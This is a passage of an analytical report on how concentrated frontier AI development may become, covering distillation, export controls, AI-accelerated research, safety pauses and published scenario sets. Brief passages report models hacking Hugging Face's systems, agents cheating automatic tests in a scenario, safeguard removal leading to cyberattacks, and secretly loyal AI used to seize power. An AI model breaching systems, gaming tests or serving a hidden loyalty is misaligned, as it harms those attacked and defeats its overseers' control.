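If followers catch up by copying released models, a leader can slow them by not releasing its best ones. Suppose distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by two-thirds, and both the leader's and the follower's budgets grow 2.4-fold a year. As a rough estimate from the lag formula, losing access to the leader's outputs would then add three to six months to the follower's lag, depending on how fast algorithms improve. That would roughly double the lag on Epoch's general index, but it wouldn't hold a determined follower back for years.

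Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, because capability rises slowly with extra compute and algorithms keep improving. On their account, a follower does not need to copy a released model, but it does need enough chips and must discover or learn the better algorithms, which becomes harder as the leaders grow more secretive.

Anthropic provided a partial test in April 2026, when it limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. Mythos was the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was the second. OpenAI can't have caught up in a few weeks by copying a model that few people could use, so the restriction did nothing to hold back a rival with similar resources. By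 selling access to GPT-5.5, OpenAI also gave weaker followers a comparable model to learn from.

Those weaker followers had apparently not caught up with Mythos by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.3 was available by August, so if Epoch measures the lag from its release, the model had only reached the closed frontier's February level, before Mythos existed. But six months without matching Mythos is within the normal lag for cyber tasks, so this doesn't yet show that the restriction delayed anyone.

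Kimi K3 is a more disputed case. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3*. Moonshot says K3's gains came from architectural changes. Both accounts could be partly true. Fable 5 had been available for only weeks when K3 appeared, so Moonshot could hardly have used its answers before the last stages of training. Most of the work on a model of that size must have come earlier.

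Most leading developers need the revenue they would lose by withholding a model. Withholding part of its output costs them less. Developers often hide a reasoning model's intermediate steps, which are especially useful as training data. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to reconstruct such steps for answers it had already given, and OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models.

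Any one leader's precautions against copying also lose much of their effect if another leader sells a similar model with weaker protection, because followers can copy that model instead. According to one of Reuters' unnamed sources, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. A single leader with a large advantage could stop this kind of copying by itself, so withholding models would do more to preserve one actor's existing lead than to protect a group of three or four.

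### Running a model and training the next one

Export controls can limit how many copies of a model a company runs and whether it can train a successor, but they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, for example, operators of data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips supply. Operators already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

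A company just below the limit, with 750 chips, could serve a model the size of Kimi K3 to a modest number of customers. If each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes one byte, one copy fills the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so the company could run about 20 copies. Training even the much smaller Kimi K2.5, which Epoch estimates took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would occupy all 750 chips for about ten and a half months at 28% of peak speed. That would leave no chips for experiments, and the finished model would be well behind the leaders.

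Even running models on a large scale takes chips that are hard to get. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the world's capacity to generate tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Efficient open models can do more with scarce hardware. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long attack simulations cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But prices also reflect profit margins, and DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the simulation.

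The new rule seems likely to hurt Moonshot badly, because the company rents its chips and prefers overseas suppliers. According to the same Reuters report, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of those suppliers, which could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5. The forecasts come from anonymous sources who spoke while operators could still apply for licences, so the delays may be shorter.

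Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing access to American models' outputs for distillation slows post-training and so delays intermediate releases, while losing overseas chips slows the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. He expects the gap with the leading American models to widen in the near term.

In the long term, US export controls could make frontier AI development less concentrated. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. The consultant Paul Triolo thinks 2027 will show whether systems built on these chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, Chinese developers will have a supply of chips that the US government can't cut off, and export controls will have helped to create a second, independent group of frontier developers.

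### How many actors this adds

The followers differ in size and business. Alibaba is a technology giant with its own cloud business, and Google and Nvidia publish open-weight models alongside their more profitable products. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which made the strongest open-weight models of 2026, are much smaller, but they are far from ordinary start-ups because following the leaders costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even so, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

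A researcher who has spoken to most of the Chinese laboratories, quoted by PodRocket, considers the smaller ones severely short of resources, with no immediate way to expand training as the large American companies have. Alibaba and ByteDance have more money but are more cautious about safety and security, so they may be less willing to publish a frontier model.

Chip restrictions could push out some larger followers before smaller ones. Triolo says that Alibaba and Moonshot depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, so a smaller company that already uses Huawei's chips could cope better than Alibaba. So far, diffusion has added perhaps five or six companies to the American leaders as plausible candidates for AGI-scale training. Thousands of other organisations can run and adapt the models these companies publish, but very few could train the next one themselves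 if the companies stopped publishing.

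## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the lead

A follower that stays four months behind the leader can still fall further behind in capability if the leader makes more progress in each month. AI could bring this about by speeding up AI research:

1. The leader uses its best model to speed up its own research.
2. The follower has only an older model, so its research speeds up less, or later.
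3. Even if the follower's lag in months stays the same, the gap in capability grows.

If the leader's research becomes ten times faster, it makes as much progress in four months as it used to make in 40. After those four months, a follower that is still four months behind lacks what used to be 40 months of progress. In general, the gap in progress equals the follower's lag in time multiplied by the leader's average research speed during that lag.

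The lag may change, however. The table shows the position a year after a leader with a four-month lead suddenly begins doing research ten times as fast.

| Follower's AI research tools | Gap in old-speed months | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the leader's from the start | 4 | 0.4 |
| As good as the leader's, but four months later | 40 | 4 |
| Good enough to triple its speed from the start | 88 | 8.8 |
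| None | 112 | 11.2 |

The follower's lag shrinks to about 12 days if the leader shares its tools immediately, but nearly triples if the follower never gets any. The argument therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research and how soon others get the same help.

### How much faster research has become

Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

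According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. To get this figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The figure is therefore self-reported and depends on ratings by Anthropic's own product.

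The 26% figure also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90% of the time it takes. At Anthropic, human review already became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

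The newest evidence is an outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of work at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR's central estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal about seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

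The table compares this with other estimates. METR's figure for all developers comes from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the figure for Opus 5.5 comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | Anthropic |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Anthropic |
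| Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | METR, with Anthropic's data |
| Benchmark scores of all developers' models | 1.4 | METR |
| Employees' own productivity, October 2026 | about 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |

The last row measures something different from the others. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because employees gave quick answers and individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its sample size and framing.

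In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

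Faster progress can have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but attributed it to reasoning models. METR's baseline period already includes the arrival of those models, so its estimate should reflect a further speed-up. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic used to lag on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. METR warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow.

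Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR examined only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals. The figure for all developers is lower, which may be because Anthropic is speeding up more, but METR offers other possible explanations, such as Anthropic tuning its models less closely to benchmarks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that nearly all evidence on automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release.

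### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Research can run twice as fast without speeding up indefinitely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if a developer added no people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

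Here r is the proportional increase in a developer's research effort from a one-point improvement in its model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the extra algorithmic efficiency from extra effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return at 1 because both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.

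The condition therefore holds if r is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey and spread it over the 16 points by which models had improved since early 2025, which gives about 9% a point. At that rate, a one-point improvement leads to about 0.6 of a point more, then another 0.3, and the effect dies away.

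The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high, which would put the feedback even further below the threshold. But the effect of each extra point seems to be growing. In the October polls, employees reported twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken at face value, that doubling would work out to more than 15% a point if the newer model scored less than five points higher. The polls are too weak to establish this, but they show how quickly the answer could change. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

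Below the threshold, the speed-up levels off unless the developer keeps adding chips and staff, so a rival that stays a fixed number of months behind faces a limited gap in capability. Above it, research keeps getting faster, and the gap grows every month even if the rival falls no further behind in time. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could then become large differences in capability and power.

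### Experiments, chips and diminishing returns

AI systems can propose and code experiments quickly, but running them still requires chips. Suppose research output is the square root of labour multiplied by experiments. If AI supplies a hundred times as much labour and the number of experiments stays the same, output rises only tenfold. If every new idea needs its own experiment, the extra labour adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an attempt to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but its results were inconclusive.

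A shortage of experiments would limit the leader's speed-up, but it would also favour developers with many chips. Among the companies with the best models, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, so they could gain more from an equally good AI researcher. Small followers would gain least. Running AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A follower with an equally good model but few chips could run only a small fraction of that number.

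Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability equals the size of the training run multiplied by the smaller of that size and the quality of the algorithms. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 changes nothing until the developer also gets more compute. But the best methods may have needed large runs in the past because developers with growing budgets looked for such methods. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

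Returns from using AI to do AI research may also diminish. AI currently helps most with problems where a program can check the answer, and some of these leave little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. If two parts of training each take half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. The leader would pull ahead by getting such a gain first, but the follower would close the gap once it got the same gain.

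METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Whether followers get the same tools

Rivals already use one another's models. Second Thoughts reports that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and that several threatened to leave if they had to switch. A leader that sells its best research tool also speeds up the research of everyone who buys it, including rivals.

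Leading in AI research tools has not yet given any company a secure advantage. Early in 2026, Anthropic had the strongest coding agent, the kind of product that speeds up AI research most, but by May many insiders were moving back to OpenAI. Second Thoughts also argues that the two companies' lead over everyone else predates useful AI research tools and comes from early success attracting money, customers and staff. Their present position is therefore little evidence that AI-assisted research creates a lasting lead.

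However, the tools on sale may not be the best ones. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased and include three that finished training between July and October. Counting only released models, thezvi concedes, one can argue that progress has barely sped up apart from a jump with Mythos.

Followers may also need to learn how to use the tools. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly on the grounds that the redacted details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, part of Anthropic's speed-up comes from knowledge that a rival could copy or acquire by hiring Anthropic's researchers.

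Several companies may automate AI research at about the same time. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. Its target date is March 2028. If OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google all succeed within a few months of one another, automated research would put them further ahead of smaller followers but would not necessarily leave one of them in control.

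Some people expect AGI to come from an ecosystem of firms, because a leader that depends on investors, suppliers and customers can't keep its best AI for its own research. The leader would often have to sell through firms that adapt AI to particular businesses, so revenue might arrive slowly. The scenario AI 2027 draws on a forecast in which OpenAI charges up to $20,000 a month for a research agent, but rivals less than a year behind would probably undercut that price.

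Anthropic's finances in 2026 weaken this argument. Less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers, and it could sell its older models while keeping newer ones for research. Its cash after the share sale would also cover its compute commitments for at least a year. It could not withhold its best models for many years, but it might not need to. A year of private use yields two years of progress if research runs at twice the old speed, and ten years if it runs at ten times that speed. The need for customers therefore restrains a leader much more at the speeds measured in 2026 than it would after a tenfold speedup.

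Even where suppliers and investors do restrain the leader, their influence doesn't make them able to train AGI themselves.

### What a pause does to the lead

A leader that pauses for safety while a follower continues loses a month of its lead for every month it stops. This holds even when the gap is 40 months of work at the old speed, as long as the follower gets equally good tools four months after the leader, because it can then close the gap in four months. A follower stuck at the old speed would need 40 months. So a leader that has kept its speed-up to itself can pause for much longer before being caught than one whose rivals will soon have the same tools. Followers that rely on copying new releases would also slow down during a pause, since they would have nothing new to copy.

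Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. That is an eighth of a four-month lead over open-weight developers, but more than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a new model typically holds first place. The pause probably set OpenAI back by less than two weeks, because other training could continue. OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic that autumn, but the poor reception of GPT-6.2 is a more obvious cause than the pause.

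A leader that pauses alone therefore risks letting its closest rival catch up, so leaders have a reason to want others to pause too. In June, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and was cautious about one laboratory pausing alone. In September, Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. OpenAI's Sam Altman thought companies could pace themselves without being told to.

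These statements did not visibly slow Anthropic down. METR was working there when Amodei made his call, and in October it found that the company was still improving its models at about twice the old rate. This doesn't prove the call was insincere, since a company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too.

The design of an agreement would affect the lead. If all developers stop and restart on the same days, the leader keeps its advantage. A limit based on capability would shrink that advantage. IFP, an American think tank, proposes setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. The leader would reach a threshold first, and followers could keep advancing until they reached it too. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers or building new applications. More people would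 get access to existing models in the meantime.

Neither design works for long if capable developers stay outside it. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers four months behind could catch up in about four months, or somewhat later if they lacked chips or models to copy. Four developers could agree on a pause and check one another more easily than forty could. But the four would then have a reason to keep newcomers out, because each new developer could break the agreement.

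## Scenarios of concentrated and less concentrated AI development

Training costs, revenue, financing, diffusion and automated research could combine in many ways, and a government could override them all. Researchers explore these combinations by writing scenarios, usually in sets. Comparing the scenarios in a set can show which assumptions make the outcomes differ. But the published sets use different definitions of "concentrated". Some definitions are based on the number of companies, some on the number of countries, and one on where in the industry the profits go.

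### How a set of scenarios is made

A typical set takes five steps:

1. List the things that could change the outcome and that nobody can predict well.
2. Choose two of them and give each two or more possible values.
3. Cross them in a grid, so that every combination has its own cell.
4. Write a story for each cell and state what it assumes.
5. Check that the assumptions within each story can all be true together.

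Suppose AGI-scale training costs either $1 billion or $100 billion, and other developers need either months or years to learn the leader's methods. Expensive training and slow learning leave a few actors in control, while cheap training and fast learning let many develop AGI. If training is cheap but learning is slow, one inventor could stay ahead for years even though hundreds of companies could pay for the same training run. If training is expensive but learning is fast, only the richest rivals catch up, and everyone else has to wait for training costs to fall.

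Scenario grids usually have only two variables because the number of cells grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024. The variables left out become background assumptions, which readers may not notice.

Europe 2031, a scenario by a group of investors, AI researchers and policy experts, tells a single story instead of using a grid. It follows Europe's slide into dependence on foreign AI. Semafor's *Europe should build AI*, by one of the co-authors, names AI 2027 as the inspiration. The scenario's text, *Europe2031* by Chivers, argues that DeepSeek did not make catching up cheap. It says efficiency and compute reinforce each other, because a developer with more chips finds shortcuts more easily.

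In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, the critic frederike replies that the conclusion depends on a chain of assumptions, including that there is no cheap route to the frontier and that Washington and Beijing ban open models. The story vividly describes what happens if Europe ignores a real danger, but not what Europe would lose by spending billions on a false one. A set of scenarios could have included one in which the cheap route exists.

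### Centralisation and the balance of power

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight scenarios that vary in how centralised AGI development is and how AGI affects world politics. Development is either a tight race between several actors or led by one, and each case is combined with four possible effects on world politics. They drafted an initial set of scenarios from the literature, tested it in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised it.

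| Scenario | Place on the centralisation axis | Result | Who can build AGI in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | several actors | the US gains | companies and laboratories in the US, Europe, China and Japan |
| Cold War 2 | several actors | US adversaries gain | large firms and states, led by the US and China |
| The Wild Frontier | several actors | the US and its adversaries both lose | many states, companies and other groups |
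| The Corked Bottle | several actors | a treaty halts AGI | a few, because training stays expensive |
| The New '90s | one actor | the US gains | American companies under government control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | one actor | China gains | China leads |
| The AGI Coup | one actor | the US and its adversaries both lose | a few well-funded companies |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | one actor | conflict halts AGI | the US leads until China takes drastic action |

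A scenario's position on the axis doesn't reliably show how many developers it has. In both Cold War 2 and The AGI Coup, a few large organisations develop AGI, yet the two scenarios sit at opposite ends of the axis. In The New '90s, the "one actor" is a country, and both small and large American companies develop AGI in its data centres. If a concentrated world can have at most about five developers, only the coalition of democracies and The Wild Frontier clearly have too many.

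The New '90s is the fullest scenario of concentrated development. In it, AI is better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and pays for much of the infrastructure. Other countries fall more than a year behind. Pavel and colleagues suggest several possible reasons without choosing among them, such as export controls, better protection against theft, or foreign developers failing to find a method that needs fewer chips. The scenario therefore assumes the fourth economic premise, that others can't catch up in time, and also assumes that the money is available. A lead of more than a year would be longer than the 2026 estimates of the followers' lag.

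The Wild Frontier instead assumes that export controls fail, chips are easy to buy, and AGI spreads because developers publish it, thieves steal it, or training proves cheap. Companies, criminals and political radicals all use it for their own ends. Published or stolen weights alone mostly create new users, so for development to become less concentrated, some of those users must use the readily available chips to develop AI themselves.

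The coalition scenario is more explicit about its dependence on commercial revenue. Private firms will keep paying for development only if AGI earns them money, and if it doesn't, the US government would have to invest much more. Pavel and colleagues also admit that a fast follower might get most of the benefit without ever leading, which would make a technical lead less valuable than the scenario assumes.

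These scenarios are not forecasts. Pavel and colleagues chose outcomes for their impact rather than their probability, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe deserves planning. They asked interviewees which outcome was most likely, but published themes from the answers rather than a count. The interviewees were unsure how centralised development would be, but thought policymakers could influence it through export controls, rules on who may do AI research, and the choice to fund a few developers or many. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive.

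Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes also influence each other. Cheaper training makes it harder for any one country to dominate, so some cells of the grid are harder to reach than others, although they describe a scenario for each.

### Centralisation and the speed of progress

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), uses the speed of progress as a variable instead of the political outcome. In its scenarios, either automated research makes capabilities grow rapidly or progress levels off, and either one dominant actor or several competing ones lead development. These two variables would give four combinations, but there are five scenarios because CFG built them on a broader framework with further factors. Each scenario has two endings and a list of baseline assumptions, which makes its premises easier to find than in most fiction of this kind.

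In the scenario called Big AI, three American companies are level with one another and two more are close behind. An invented company, OmniAI, has always published its weights, but its investors persuade it to keep its best models closed. The United States then restricts open models, and the endings diverge:

- In The agent economy, the US rule bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union responds by requiring openness from every publicly funded model, and a European company trains a competitive system on a new European cluster.
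- In Silicon blackmail, the rule also stops cloud companies abroad from hosting such training runs, and Washington threatens to cut off chips to anyone who disobeys. The five American companies reportedly agree to stay out of one another's markets. When Europe tightens its regulation, they begin to withdraw their services.

Both endings start from the same companies and training costs but differ because of law and European investment, so the economic premises alone don't determine the outcome even within one scenario. The five companies in "Silicon blackmail" also fit neither end of CFG's axis, since no single company dominates and the five have largely stopped competing.

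Big AI assumes the first premise when it describes the billions of dollars needed for training as an insurmountable barrier to newcomers. A few billion dollars would not stop the richest companies or most large governments. The scenario depends more on the leaders' control of chips, cloud services, data and distribution, and on the legal ban, which serves the same purpose as the fourth premise by keeping open models away from the frontier.

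Plateau is a less concentrated scenario. Developers run out of good data, AI agents learn to cheat on automatic tests, and investors lose interest. The leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the compute of any earlier public model. In one ending, the run disappoints, many start-ups fold, and cheap local models become part of ordinary life. Only the use of AI has spread, though CFG calls the result democratised. The biggest companies are the ones that survive the downturn, so fewer organisations could pay for another attempt at AGI. This scenario assumes that the third premise fails and that present methods stall, so it leaves open who would control AGI if it arrived later.

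In the other ending, the run succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and OmniAI publishes an equally good model four months later. A group of outsiders removes the model's safeguards, a wave of cyberattacks follows, and governments in the United States, Europe and China ban the publication of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The world moves from open to closed during the story because openness causes the damage that leads to the ban.

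Take-off, the fastest of the five scenarios, combines concentrated development with wide access. FrontierAI releases a model that it calls AGI, and almost nobody outside the company knows that the model is already five months old. Because research is running at three times its earlier pace, those five months are equivalent to fifteen months of research at the earlier pace.

CFG chose its scenarios to be varied and thought-provoking as well as plausible, and gives none of them a probability. It does consider futures without major disruption unlikely, since even existing AI systems can change work and institutions a great deal.

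### Interchangeable models and the cost of entry

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) asks who would profit, leaving out speed and geopolitics. His variables are how interchangeable models become and how much capital a competitive model requires.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Who can train a leading model | Where value collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | interchangeable | low | more companies than today | applications and distribution |
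| Brent Crude AI | interchangeable | high | a few very large companies | infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | different in each field | low | different companies in different fields | fields with private data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | different | high | companies with the capital of a hyperscaler | frontier developers, as oligopoly profits |

Big AI is again the concentrated case. Scaling keeps improving models, so each generation needs more compute, money and private data than the last. Gahntz considers it the only one of the four scenarios that would justify the valuations of the frontier laboratories. Generic AI is the least concentrated case for general-purpose models. Training becomes cheap enough for more companies to reach the frontier, and models come to resemble off-patent medicines.

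This grid treats the first premise as a variable instead of assuming it. The second and fourth premises share the other axis, because interchangeable models could result from fast copying and would leave developers with little profit. Brent Crude AI is therefore puzzling, because price competition between identical models would leave no money for research. Some developers would have to leave the market, and the survivors could then raise their prices, unless scarce chips keep prices up, as limited capacity does for oil, or developers can fund themselves with profits from other businesses. The scenario therefore depends on the third premise, that someone keeps paying.

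Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four markets. In Generic AI, there may be plenty of developers, but Europe still runs its models on hyperscalers' data centres and foreign hardware. In Specialized Frontiers, concentration persists among the suppliers of compute and might get worse among the companies that sell applications. An axis that counts developers would put a world with many developers and one chip maker at the decentralised end, missing the chip maker's dominance. USV's *Four Futures*, an investor's blog post, makes a different simplification. It sorts futures by the speed of progress and the openness of frontier models, but it equates open with many competing models and closed with one or a few rulers, so its grid has no place for a single developer that publishes everything.

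Gahntz adds that chip and compute providers win in each of his scenarios. History gives some reason to doubt this. *Up the Stack* looks at railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines, and finds that the companies that built the infrastructure rarely kept the value it created. Telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years during the late-1990s boom, prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as profit. If data centres follow that pattern, their owners could do poorly in three or four of Gahntz's markets.

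But a chip maker with thin margins could still ration chips. The historical cases therefore weaken the claim that compute providers always get rich much more than they weaken the claim that these providers remain a point of control.

Gahntz thinks the structure of the market is unsettled and advises governments to prepare for several futures. Some of the measures he proposes would help in most of those futures, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

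### One national project

In many of these stories, a government concentrates development on purpose. In the most direct example, CFG's Arms race, the US President fears China and brings the three leading laboratories into a secret programme that only about 200 people know about. The programme runs in government-owned data centres with no outside connection. China merges its own developers into a single consortium. The two governments now decide what the companies build, although several of them could have continued on their own.

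RAND's scenarios suggest what might lead a government to take control of AI development. In The New '90s, AI favours attackers, and the US government takes control. In the coalition scenario, attack and defence stay roughly balanced, and the US government lets companies spread AGI at home and among allies. How much AGI helps attackers could therefore affect the number of developers as much as any price does, although this factor is missing from the economic argument.

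Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) evaluates whether a merger would be wise by comparing one Western project with several. The main strategic attraction of a merger is speed. A project with all the projects' chips should move faster, and a larger lead over China would give it time to pause when its systems became dangerous.

At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Under the lag formula for followers, that advantage would add roughly four to seven months to the present lead if budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, depending on how fast algorithms improve. This would be a substantial gain, but the estimate assumes that the project uses every chip, including those now serving customers, and that China does not respond.

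Forethought expects China to respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American models, or even blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. Half a year of reorganisation would cancel most or all of the gain. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment, however large its lead.

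The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state, but it would also be a more valuable target, and a government could choose to protect several projects. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models away from less capable thieves than from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

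Forethought is more confident that a single project would increase the risk of concentrated power. When there are several projects, each has experts who can recognise and expose misconduct at the others, and each has to sell good models to keep up. A single project would lack those checks and would work closely with one government under one President. It could keep its best systems to itself, and its leaders could more easily build AI that was secretly loyal to them. In the worst case, a small group could use that AI to seize permanent control.

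Careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a government can abandon a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but it calls the question very unclear. A reader who worries more about losing control of AI than about a coup, and who believes that a single project would pause, could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer one project.

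### Licences and thresholds

A government can also leave companies independent and limit how many may take part. In CFG's Licensed utopia, an international treaty lets companies develop AI freely up to a capability threshold. Above it they need a licence, which requires approved safety techniques, frequent audits and strict security. Licensed companies pay a lump sum and a 25% tax, and the treaty countries share the proceeds. The few companies that qualify produce extraordinary growth, and people worry about their power. After a foreign state tries to steal a model, the treaty countries temporarily stop issuing licences, which protects existing licence holders.

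The free-entry model used earlier for AI revenue shows how such charges affect the number of firms. If customers spend $400 billion a year and each developer needs $20 billion for research, the market supports at most four developers. A 25% tax on revenue leaves $300 billion and lowers the limit to three (the square root of 300 ÷ 20 is about 3.9). A flat charge is harder on small developers than on large ones. CFG doesn't specify the amount, but a $1 billion fee would add 5% to a leader's $20 billion research budget and triple the costs of a follower that spends $500 million.

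Rules can burden the largest companies most, because a threshold can exempt everybody below it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 probably took about a seventeenth of the compute at which CFG's fictional bans apply. Such a ban would at first affect mainly the leaders, but it would cover more developers every year unless the threshold rose with the frontier.

The type of duty also matters. A small developer might meet a security standard by renting a secure data centre, but an open developer can comply with a ban on publishing weights only by no longer releasing open models. In CFG's Big AI, executives of the leading laboratories privately urge the President to restrict open models, and critics accuse them of using safety to get rid of competitors. Both sides could have a point, since the same rule can prevent misuse and protect incumbents.

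Officials may have their own reasons to accept a small number of companies. *Who Will Make Money on AI*, from the think tank CNAS, notes that concentration across the layers of the industry affects how well the government can guide private development. A small group of companies is easier to inspect but harder to replace if it refuses to cooperate, as Europe discovers in the Silicon blackmail scenario.

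### The case for a multipolar world

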